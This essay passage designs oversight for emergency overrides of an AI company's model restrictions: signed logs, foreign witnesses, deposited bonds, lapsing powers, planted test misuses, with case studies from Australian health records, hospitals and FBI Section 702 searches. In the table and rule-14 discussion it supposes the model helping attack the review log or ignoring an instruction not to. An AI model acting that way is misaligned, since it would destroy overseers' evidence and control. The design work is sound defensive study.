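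A list like this protects the log well, but it restrains only the override. The inspectors general lost their jobs through an ordinary personnel decision, which no limit on emergency powers would have prevented. The parties should therefore also limit the company's ordinary powers over its reviewers. From the start of an override until the reviewers sign their finding, the company should need the agency's consent to end the auditor's contract, reduce her budget or withdraw her access. The fund that pays her should hold a year's fees in advance, so that the company can't stop the inquiry by refusing to pay. These measures wouldn't stop a government that is willing to change or ignore the law.

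### Witnesses in several countries

If all seven of the log's witnesses were in one country, its government could order them to sign a false version of the log or to stop signing. Any three witnesses can make a split view possible or block the log, so no country should host more than two, and the seven must be spread across at least four countries. Two governments acting together could still control four witnesses, so the parties should avoid countries that usually cooperate on such matters.

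Witnesses preserve evidence but can't penalise anyone, while foreign authorities sometimes can. After the *Slaughter* ruling, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to examine whether the ruling affects an agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States. When the Commission approved the agreement, it referred to the independence of the Federal Trade Commission. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the agreement stays in force unless the European Commission amends or withdraws its approval or a court strikes it down.

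The response so far is a letter, which would not deter a company in the middle of a misuse. An override agreement could set an automatic consequence. If a country removed its reviewer's legal protection, trustees abroad would stop signing overrides until the parties agreed on a new reviewer. This would work only if at least three of the five trustees were outside that country, since any three can sign.

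### Evidence that outlasts its keeper

Hicks and colleagues designed VAMS, a log of requests for personal data, partly for cases in which the organisation that supplied the evidence has disappeared. A telephone company can sign its records, but if someone later steals its signing key, every record signed with that key comes into doubt, including those from before the theft. A log entry made before the theft can show that an older record is genuine, even if the company no longer exists.

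Hallam's record could survive the closure of the auditor's office in the same way. An archive abroad should receive an encrypted copy on the day of the override, which the trustees would decrypt only for the auditor's named successor. The inspectors general lost access to their networks and buildings when they lost their jobs, so an auditor who waits for signs of trouble may be locked out before sending the copy.

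Surviving evidence lowers *d* only if somebody eventually uses it. Suppose the company can certainly get rid of the auditor. Without the evidence, *d* is 1. If the evidence survives and there is a 70 per cent chance that an equally capable successor takes up the case, *d* is 0.3 and the expected penalty is 105, just enough to deter a misuse worth 100. But if the sanction arrives five years later and the company discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, the expected penalty is equivalent to a loss of only about 65 today.

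### Powers that lapse unless others renew them

Hallam's override lasted at most four hours, but the company's right to use overrides can also expire. The trustees' programs could accept override requests for 90 days at a time, and the auditor and the agency would both have to sign each renewal. A company that dismissed its auditor would then lose the override within 90 days, without anyone having to win a lawsuit. Suspending the service should be exempt, because the company must be able to stop a dangerous system even during a dispute.

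This lets either reviewer end the arrangement, but not block the override in a particular emergency. The parties can schedule each renewal a month before the arrangement expires, which leaves time to negotiate if a reviewer refuses.

Lapse works only if the company can't choose who signs the renewal. The president nominated four new inspectors general within about four months of the dismissals, and a company could replace its auditor much faster. The agency should therefore have to approve any new auditor, and the trustees should not accept her signature until it has.

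Automatic lapse also can't undo what has already been done. A company planning a misuse could wait until the day after a renewal and then have 90 days to profit. If it copied the weights, it would keep them after its power to copy them ended.

### Penalties deposited in advance

In the earlier example, the company posted a $50 million bond to deter a misuse worth $4 million. If it forfeits the bond only when reviewers find misuse, it can keep the whole amount by getting rid of the reviewers. The parties can instead require the outside holder to return the money only after a signed finding. If the company dismisses its reviewers, stops paying them or locks them out before they finish, the holder pays the bond to the other parties.

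Removing the reviewers would then cost the company $50 million for certain, while letting them work would cost it $7.5 million on average, since the chance of punishment in that example is 15 per cent. Even if the company were guilty, it would have good reason to keep its reviewers.

The holder needs rules it can apply without judging the emergency. It can check whether the company ended the auditor's contract or left an invoice unpaid. If the auditor misses her deadline, the money should stay frozen while her deputy finishes the case. The holder should also be in another country, in case the company's government wants the money returned.

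A company that removes its reviewers can still profit from a misuse worth more than the deposit. A deposit also wouldn't deter people who expect to control the courts and banks afterwards. It would do little to restrain a government agency with its own override, because taxpayers would bear the loss.

### Which actions still need prior consent

| Action | How it could weaken the review | With all the remedies in place |
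|---|---|---|
| Suspend the service | It could cut off alerts that use the same servers | Override, if the log and alerts run on separate machines |
| Restore an approved version of the model | It could bring back old accounts or logging settings | Override, if it changes only the model |
| Lift rule 14 for named accounts | The model could help someone attack the log | Override, if those accounts can't reach the log or the reviewers' systems |
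| Disconnect the company's log server | It could hide the latest entries | Override, if two outside sites hold every entry |
| Change the log's software, trustees or witnesses | Reviewers could no longer trust later entries | Prior consent |
| Dismiss or stop paying a reviewer during a review | It could end the review | Prior consent |
| Extend the override or widen its limits | It could make the emergency permanent | Prior consent |
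| Remove most of the model's restrictions for one party | It could give that party a decisive advantage | Prior consent |
| Unlock the weights | The company could use the model with no restrictions and no log | Prior consent |

Rule 14 is the hardest to decide. A model allowed to analyse malicious code for the incident team has much of the skill needed to write it, and may not follow an instruction not to attack the auditor's computers. The parties should hire outside experts to try to reach the log from the incident team's accounts during a drill in which the rule is lifted. If the experts succeed, lifting the rule should require prior consent until the company has fixed the weakness.

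Requiring consent works for the weights because the trustees hold the key, but a government needs no key to dismiss an official. If it does so during a review, the other parties can refuse to sign further overrides, let the company's power lapse and keep the evidence abroad, but they may have no way to punish the misuse that has already happened.

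## Check from usage data whether misuse is deterred

Ruth Hallam's company, the auditor and the agency set the bond and the review deadlines by guessing how often people would misuse the override and how often reviewers would notice. After a year or two, they can check some of those guesses against the record. If they were too optimistic about an action, they can require prior consent for it again.

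### Five things to count

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | Count the overrides in the log | More attacks raise it without any misuse |
| Share reviewed on time | First decisions within 72 hours, divided by all overrides | Reviewers can meet the deadline by skimming |
| Share found unjustified | Overrides that reviewers condemn, divided by those they have finished reviewing | It falls when reviewers become less careful |
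| Repeat users | Each officer's overrides, divided by her night shifts | Some shifts are busier than others |
| Emergencies in which nobody dared act | Incidents that met the trigger but led to no override, divided by all that met it | The company may not record an incident it ignored |

The auditor should take the first count from her own copy of the log and add any service suspensions that her outside monitoring detected but the log does not show.

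The last measure shows whether honest officers are too afraid to use the override. The auditor can start with the alarms that reach her directly, find the nights when both alarms sounded and neither approver answered, and ask the duty officer why she didn't use the override. She may have had a good reason, such as a milder step that worked. If she let an attack spread because she feared the review, she is more likely to say so in confidence than in front of her employer.

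One company has too few overrides for its figures to show much. If it averages four a year, it will have eight or more in about one year in 20 by chance alone. Fifty such companies would have about 200 a year in total, and that total would be unlikely to double by chance, so companies with similar overrides should pool their data.

### Few findings or few misuses?

Suppose reviewers judge 6 of those 200 overrides to be misuse. Those 6 could be nearly all the misuse or a small part of it, depending on *k*, the chance that reviewers recognise misuse. The parties can estimate *k* by planting staged misuses among the real overrides and measuring the share that reviewers recognise. Dividing 6 by that share gives a rough estimate of the total number of misuses.

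| | Findings among 200 overrides | Planted misuses recognised | Estimated misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 30% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 15% | 20 |

In the second year misuse halved, although the number of findings stayed the same. In the third year the number of findings halved because the reviewers had become worse at their work, and misuse went back up.

Reviewers can also inflate the estimate by mistaking honest overrides for misuse. If they do this with 2 per cent of honest overrides, about four of the six findings in year 1 are errors, and the real number of misuses is about 7 instead of 20. Testers should therefore plant honest overrides too, including some that look suspicious.

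Chance makes the findings even harder to interpret. If misuse fell from 20 cases a year to 10 and reviewers still recognised 30 per cent of them, findings would fall from six a year to three on average. But even if misuse had not changed, reviewers would make three or fewer findings in about one year in seven.

An outside team could stage the test cases as drills, with alarms, phone records and model logs that look real, and add a forbidden customer's account to some of the cases. It should also make a few changes without logging them, to test whether the auditor notices them in the servers' records. Reviewers must not know which cases are staged. Keeping this from them is difficult at a company with four real overrides a year, because 30 staged ones would greatly outnumber the real ones, but it is easier if the same reviewers serve many companies.

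Before each test, the team should enter a commitment to its plan in the log. Otherwise, a company caught in real misuse could claim it was only a test. The team should then open the commitment before anyone is penalized.

Planted cases measure how well reviewers recognise the tricks the testers thought of. If a company has invented a better one, *k* is lower than the tests suggest, and there is more misuse than the parties estimate.

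### Australia's emergency access

My Health Record is Australia's national system of online health summaries. Patients can restrict access to their records with a code, and health care providers can override the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. According to guidance from the OAIC (2024), the country's privacy regulator, each override lasts five days and automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

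The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2019 that monthly use of the emergency override had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. In the same period, the government switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment, and by February 2019 nine in ten Australians had a record. More records lead to more overrides, so the rise alone is not a sign of misuse. Emergency access accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of all access.

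The audit also found that 8.2 per cent of emergency accesses were to records on which the patient had set access controls. ANAO counts only these as using the function as intended. In the other 91.8 per cent, there was no restriction for the provider to override.

The figure therefore measures neither genuine emergencies nor snooping. Staff can misuse the override on a restricted record, and many who used it on unrestricted records probably misunderstood the button. ANAO concluded that providers needed more training. But patients had set an access code on only about 0.1 per cent of records by June 2019, so restricted records were dozens of times more common among emergency accesses than in the system as a whole. Some staff were evidently using the override to get past a patient's code, and we can't tell from the counts how many had a good reason.

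Designers can avoid part of this confusion by making the override available only when a rule blocks the action. If rule 14 does not block what Hallam's team wants to do, the trustees' programs should reject her override request, which would keep unneeded overrides out of the statistics.

The follow-up was weaker than the logging. The agency asked for a written explanation of every emergency access, but some organisations never replied. Some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency had no documented procedure for assessing replies. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. Although every user could expect to be asked for an explanation, *c*, the chance that a sanction follows when reviewers recognise misuse, was probably close to zero.

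A later survey by the regulator, reported in OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access* (June 2024), asked 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies about the override, which all of them had used in 2022. The survey came close to being a planted test, because the central log already held the right answers.

- Of the 222 that answered the question, 145 (65 per cent) said that no emergency access had taken place.
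- Only 37 gave the correct number of uses.
- Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs.
- About 28 per cent said they made a record of each use, but all except one of these records appeared to be incomplete.

The regulator deliberately included organisations that seemed to carry a high privacy risk, and whoever filled in the form in 2023 may not have known what a colleague did the year before. Almost all respondents said they had never identified any misuse, but this is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because most did not know that anyone had used the override. Sixteen respondents had found actual or possible misuse. Five of them said they had told the regulator, which could verify only three of those reports.

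Australian providers used emergency access 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month. The Norwegian hospital logs that Røstad and Edsberg studied were too large to audit, but three full-time reviewers could have read every Australian case at 45 minutes each. The survey prompted some organisations to look back at their past use, including accesses that may have been improper.

The survey is a good reason for Hallam's company to compare managers' accounts with the log. Once a year, the auditor could ask managers how many overrides their officers used, and then show them the count from the log.

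### A warning on the same night

Contacting people quickly seems to work better than waiting for them to look at their own logs. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had identified the access and that doing this violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

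By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2 per cent) had done it again, compared with 90 of the others (40 per cent). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the message worked without an immediate penalty, although staff may have expected one later.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the paper leaves some doubt about the method. It calls the trial nonrandomised but also says the hospital chose the warned employees at random. Its description of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, had a commercial interest in the result because he led Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

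The headline figures also make the warning's effect look broader than it was. The email mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. Of the 326 further violations by unwarned employees, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation and only 13 involved a different one. None of the warned employees opened a second patient's record, which is encouraging, but one or two persistent people in the unwarned group could account for all 13.

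The trial also started with people the system had already caught, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents first offences, such as a company's single, planned and very profitable misuse. It is better evidence about a duty officer who stretches the rules a little and does it again if nobody says anything. Reviewers should therefore contact the officer within a day of every override, even though their full inquiry may take a month.

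### What hospital staff say would deter them

In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) report a 2015 survey of 303 employees of a large Taiwanese hospital about its rules on patient records. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how closely the hospital monitored them, how certain and severe the punishment for a violation would be, and how strongly they intended to comply.

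Perceived monitoring was the strongest predictor of employees' intention to comply (coefficient 0.41), followed by certainty of punishment (0.36) and severity of punishment (0.16). A coefficient of 0.41 means that if two employees gave the same other ratings but one rated monitoring one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) higher, her intention to comply tended to be 0.41 standard deviations higher. Certainty of punishment mattered less to employees who thought the hospital monitored them closely.

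These results add only a little support to Nagin's conclusion that the chance of being caught deters more than the size of the penalty. The employees reported their intentions, which may differ from what they do, and they came from departments that were willing to take part. One of the two questions meant to measure severity asked whether the hospital disciplines employees who break the rules, which sounds more like a question about certainty. Ratings of certainty and severity also tended to rise and fall together, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.16 may be partly due to the wording of the questions.

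The survey suggests telling duty officers exactly what the override log records and who reads it. A company's board, which might order the misuse, may respond differently than a nurse would.

### FBI searches for Americans' messages

The FBI has far more data, on a power with more serious consequences. Section 702 of FISA lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Their messages with Americans go into the same database, which the FBI can search for a particular American by name or email address without a judge's approval. An agent doesn't need an emergency to run a search, so this isn't an override, but it raises the same question of whether internal rules and later checks can replace an outsider's consent.

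The early record was poor. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous opinion newsletter, says that an April 2022 surveillance court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. A letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, also mentions the donors.

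Official counts of the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data have since fallen steeply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 119,383 searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the 2025 total as having "slightly increased", although it was 34 per cent higher than in 2024. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law in 2024.

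These totals don't show the compliance rate, the share of searches that followed the rules. If 5 per cent of searches had been improper in both 2022 and 2025, the number of improper searches would have fallen from about 5,970 to 370 even if agents had chosen their searches no more carefully. We also can't work out a rate from the 278,000 improper searches, because that figure is more than twice the total for 2022 and so must cover a different period or count searches differently.

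Outsiders have little other evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece, says that nobody can independently verify the programme's compliance record. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a think tank, sued for records of violations in 2024. The FBI told the court that 39,650 pages might be relevant and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026.

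The total also doesn't show whether the kinds of searches the FBI runs have changed. Tuccille quotes a claim that "sensitive" searches, which concern journalists and political or religious organisations, rose sharply in 2025. If so, the most worrying searches became more common while the total stayed far below its 2022 level. The parties to an override should likewise count each type of action separately, because one improper lifting of rule 14 could go unnoticed in a total that includes ten harmless suspensions of the service.

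### Should the FBI need a warrant?

In 2026 Congress considered adding more review instead of requiring prior consent. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House of Representatives passed a bill in April that would have required the intelligence director's office to conduct monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American. FBI attorneys, rather than supervisors, would have approved the searches, and anyone who knowingly broke the rules would have faced criminal penalties. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

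The lower numbers make such a review much more practical. If reviewing each search took 45 minutes, the 2022 total would have required about 50 full-time reviewers, while the 2025 total would require three or four. A warrant rule would also be easier to run, since 7,413 searches a year is about 20 a day.

Supporters of a warrant want someone outside the FBI to approve a search first. Locke Step adds that a warrant application is a sworn document that can be checked later. An inspector general was able to find 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, because there were applications to read. A search without a warrant leaves only a log entry, and "nobody swears to anything." But a court had approved the Page wiretaps despite those errors, which shows that prior approval is a limited safeguard when the judge relies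 on what the applicant writes. An override can provide the same kind of evidence as a sworn application if the officer signs a detailed justification and faces a penalty for lying in it.

Administrations of both parties have argued that the FBI needs no warrant to search the messages because the agencies collected them lawfully. According to Locke Step, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that each search raises a separate constitutional question. A Brooklyn judge later ruled that searches for one US resident's messages were unconstitutional, but she allowed the evidence.

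A warrant could also come too late in an emergency, so Congress could add an exception like FISA's seven-day rule for emergency eavesdropping. Officials would still normally need prior consent, but they could override that requirement in an emergency and would have to account for it afterward.

The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection continues under a one-year certification that the surveillance court approved in March. The last day is 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November the administration asked Congress to renew the law before the newly elected Democratic majority takes office in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the new Congress would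 probably impose a stronger warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

The fall in searches since 2022 is the largest change in any of these records, but it is weak evidence for review after the fact. The procedures Congress wrote into law require approval inside the FBI, so part of the fall may come from a form of prior consent, even if a colleague gives it. A rule that makes searching more trouble also discourages proper searches, and the totals don't show how many proper searches were abandoned. The Australian figures come from a system with good logs and hardly any consequences. They show that logging alone is not enough, but not what a determined reviewer would achieve.

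A fair comparison would need similar organisations, assigned at random to have an override or not. The audit experiments in Indonesia and Brazil also used random assignment. The 50 companies could draw lots to decide which of them start using the override a year early. They would quickly learn how much damage the override prevents, but learning how much misuse it adds would take many years, because reviewers would find only a few cases a year in either group.

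### Results that should bring back prior consent

Before the first override, the parties should agree on which results would end the override power, because the company will find reasons to keep that power once it relies on it.

For rule 14, if half of recognised misuses lead to a sanction, the $50 million bond deters a misuse worth $4 million only when reviewers recognise more than 16 per cent of misuses. Recognising 9 of 30 planted misuses is just enough to show that they do, even allowing for chance. If they recognise only 8, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 14 per cent, and the company should post a larger bond or go back to asking for consent until the reviewers do better.

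The trustees can act on some results without statistics. If the servers' records show that someone lifted rule 14 without a log entry, the trustees should immediately stop signing overrides for that rule, because log-before-act should have made this impossible. They should do the same if reviewers prove deliberate misuse and no sanction follows, because the company then knows it can expect to go unpunished next time.

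If officers did nothing in three out of ten genuine emergencies because they feared the review, the parties should first check whether reviewers have been punishing honest mistakes. They should then reduce officers' personal risk while leaving the company's bond as it is. Bringing back prior consent would only make the delays worse.
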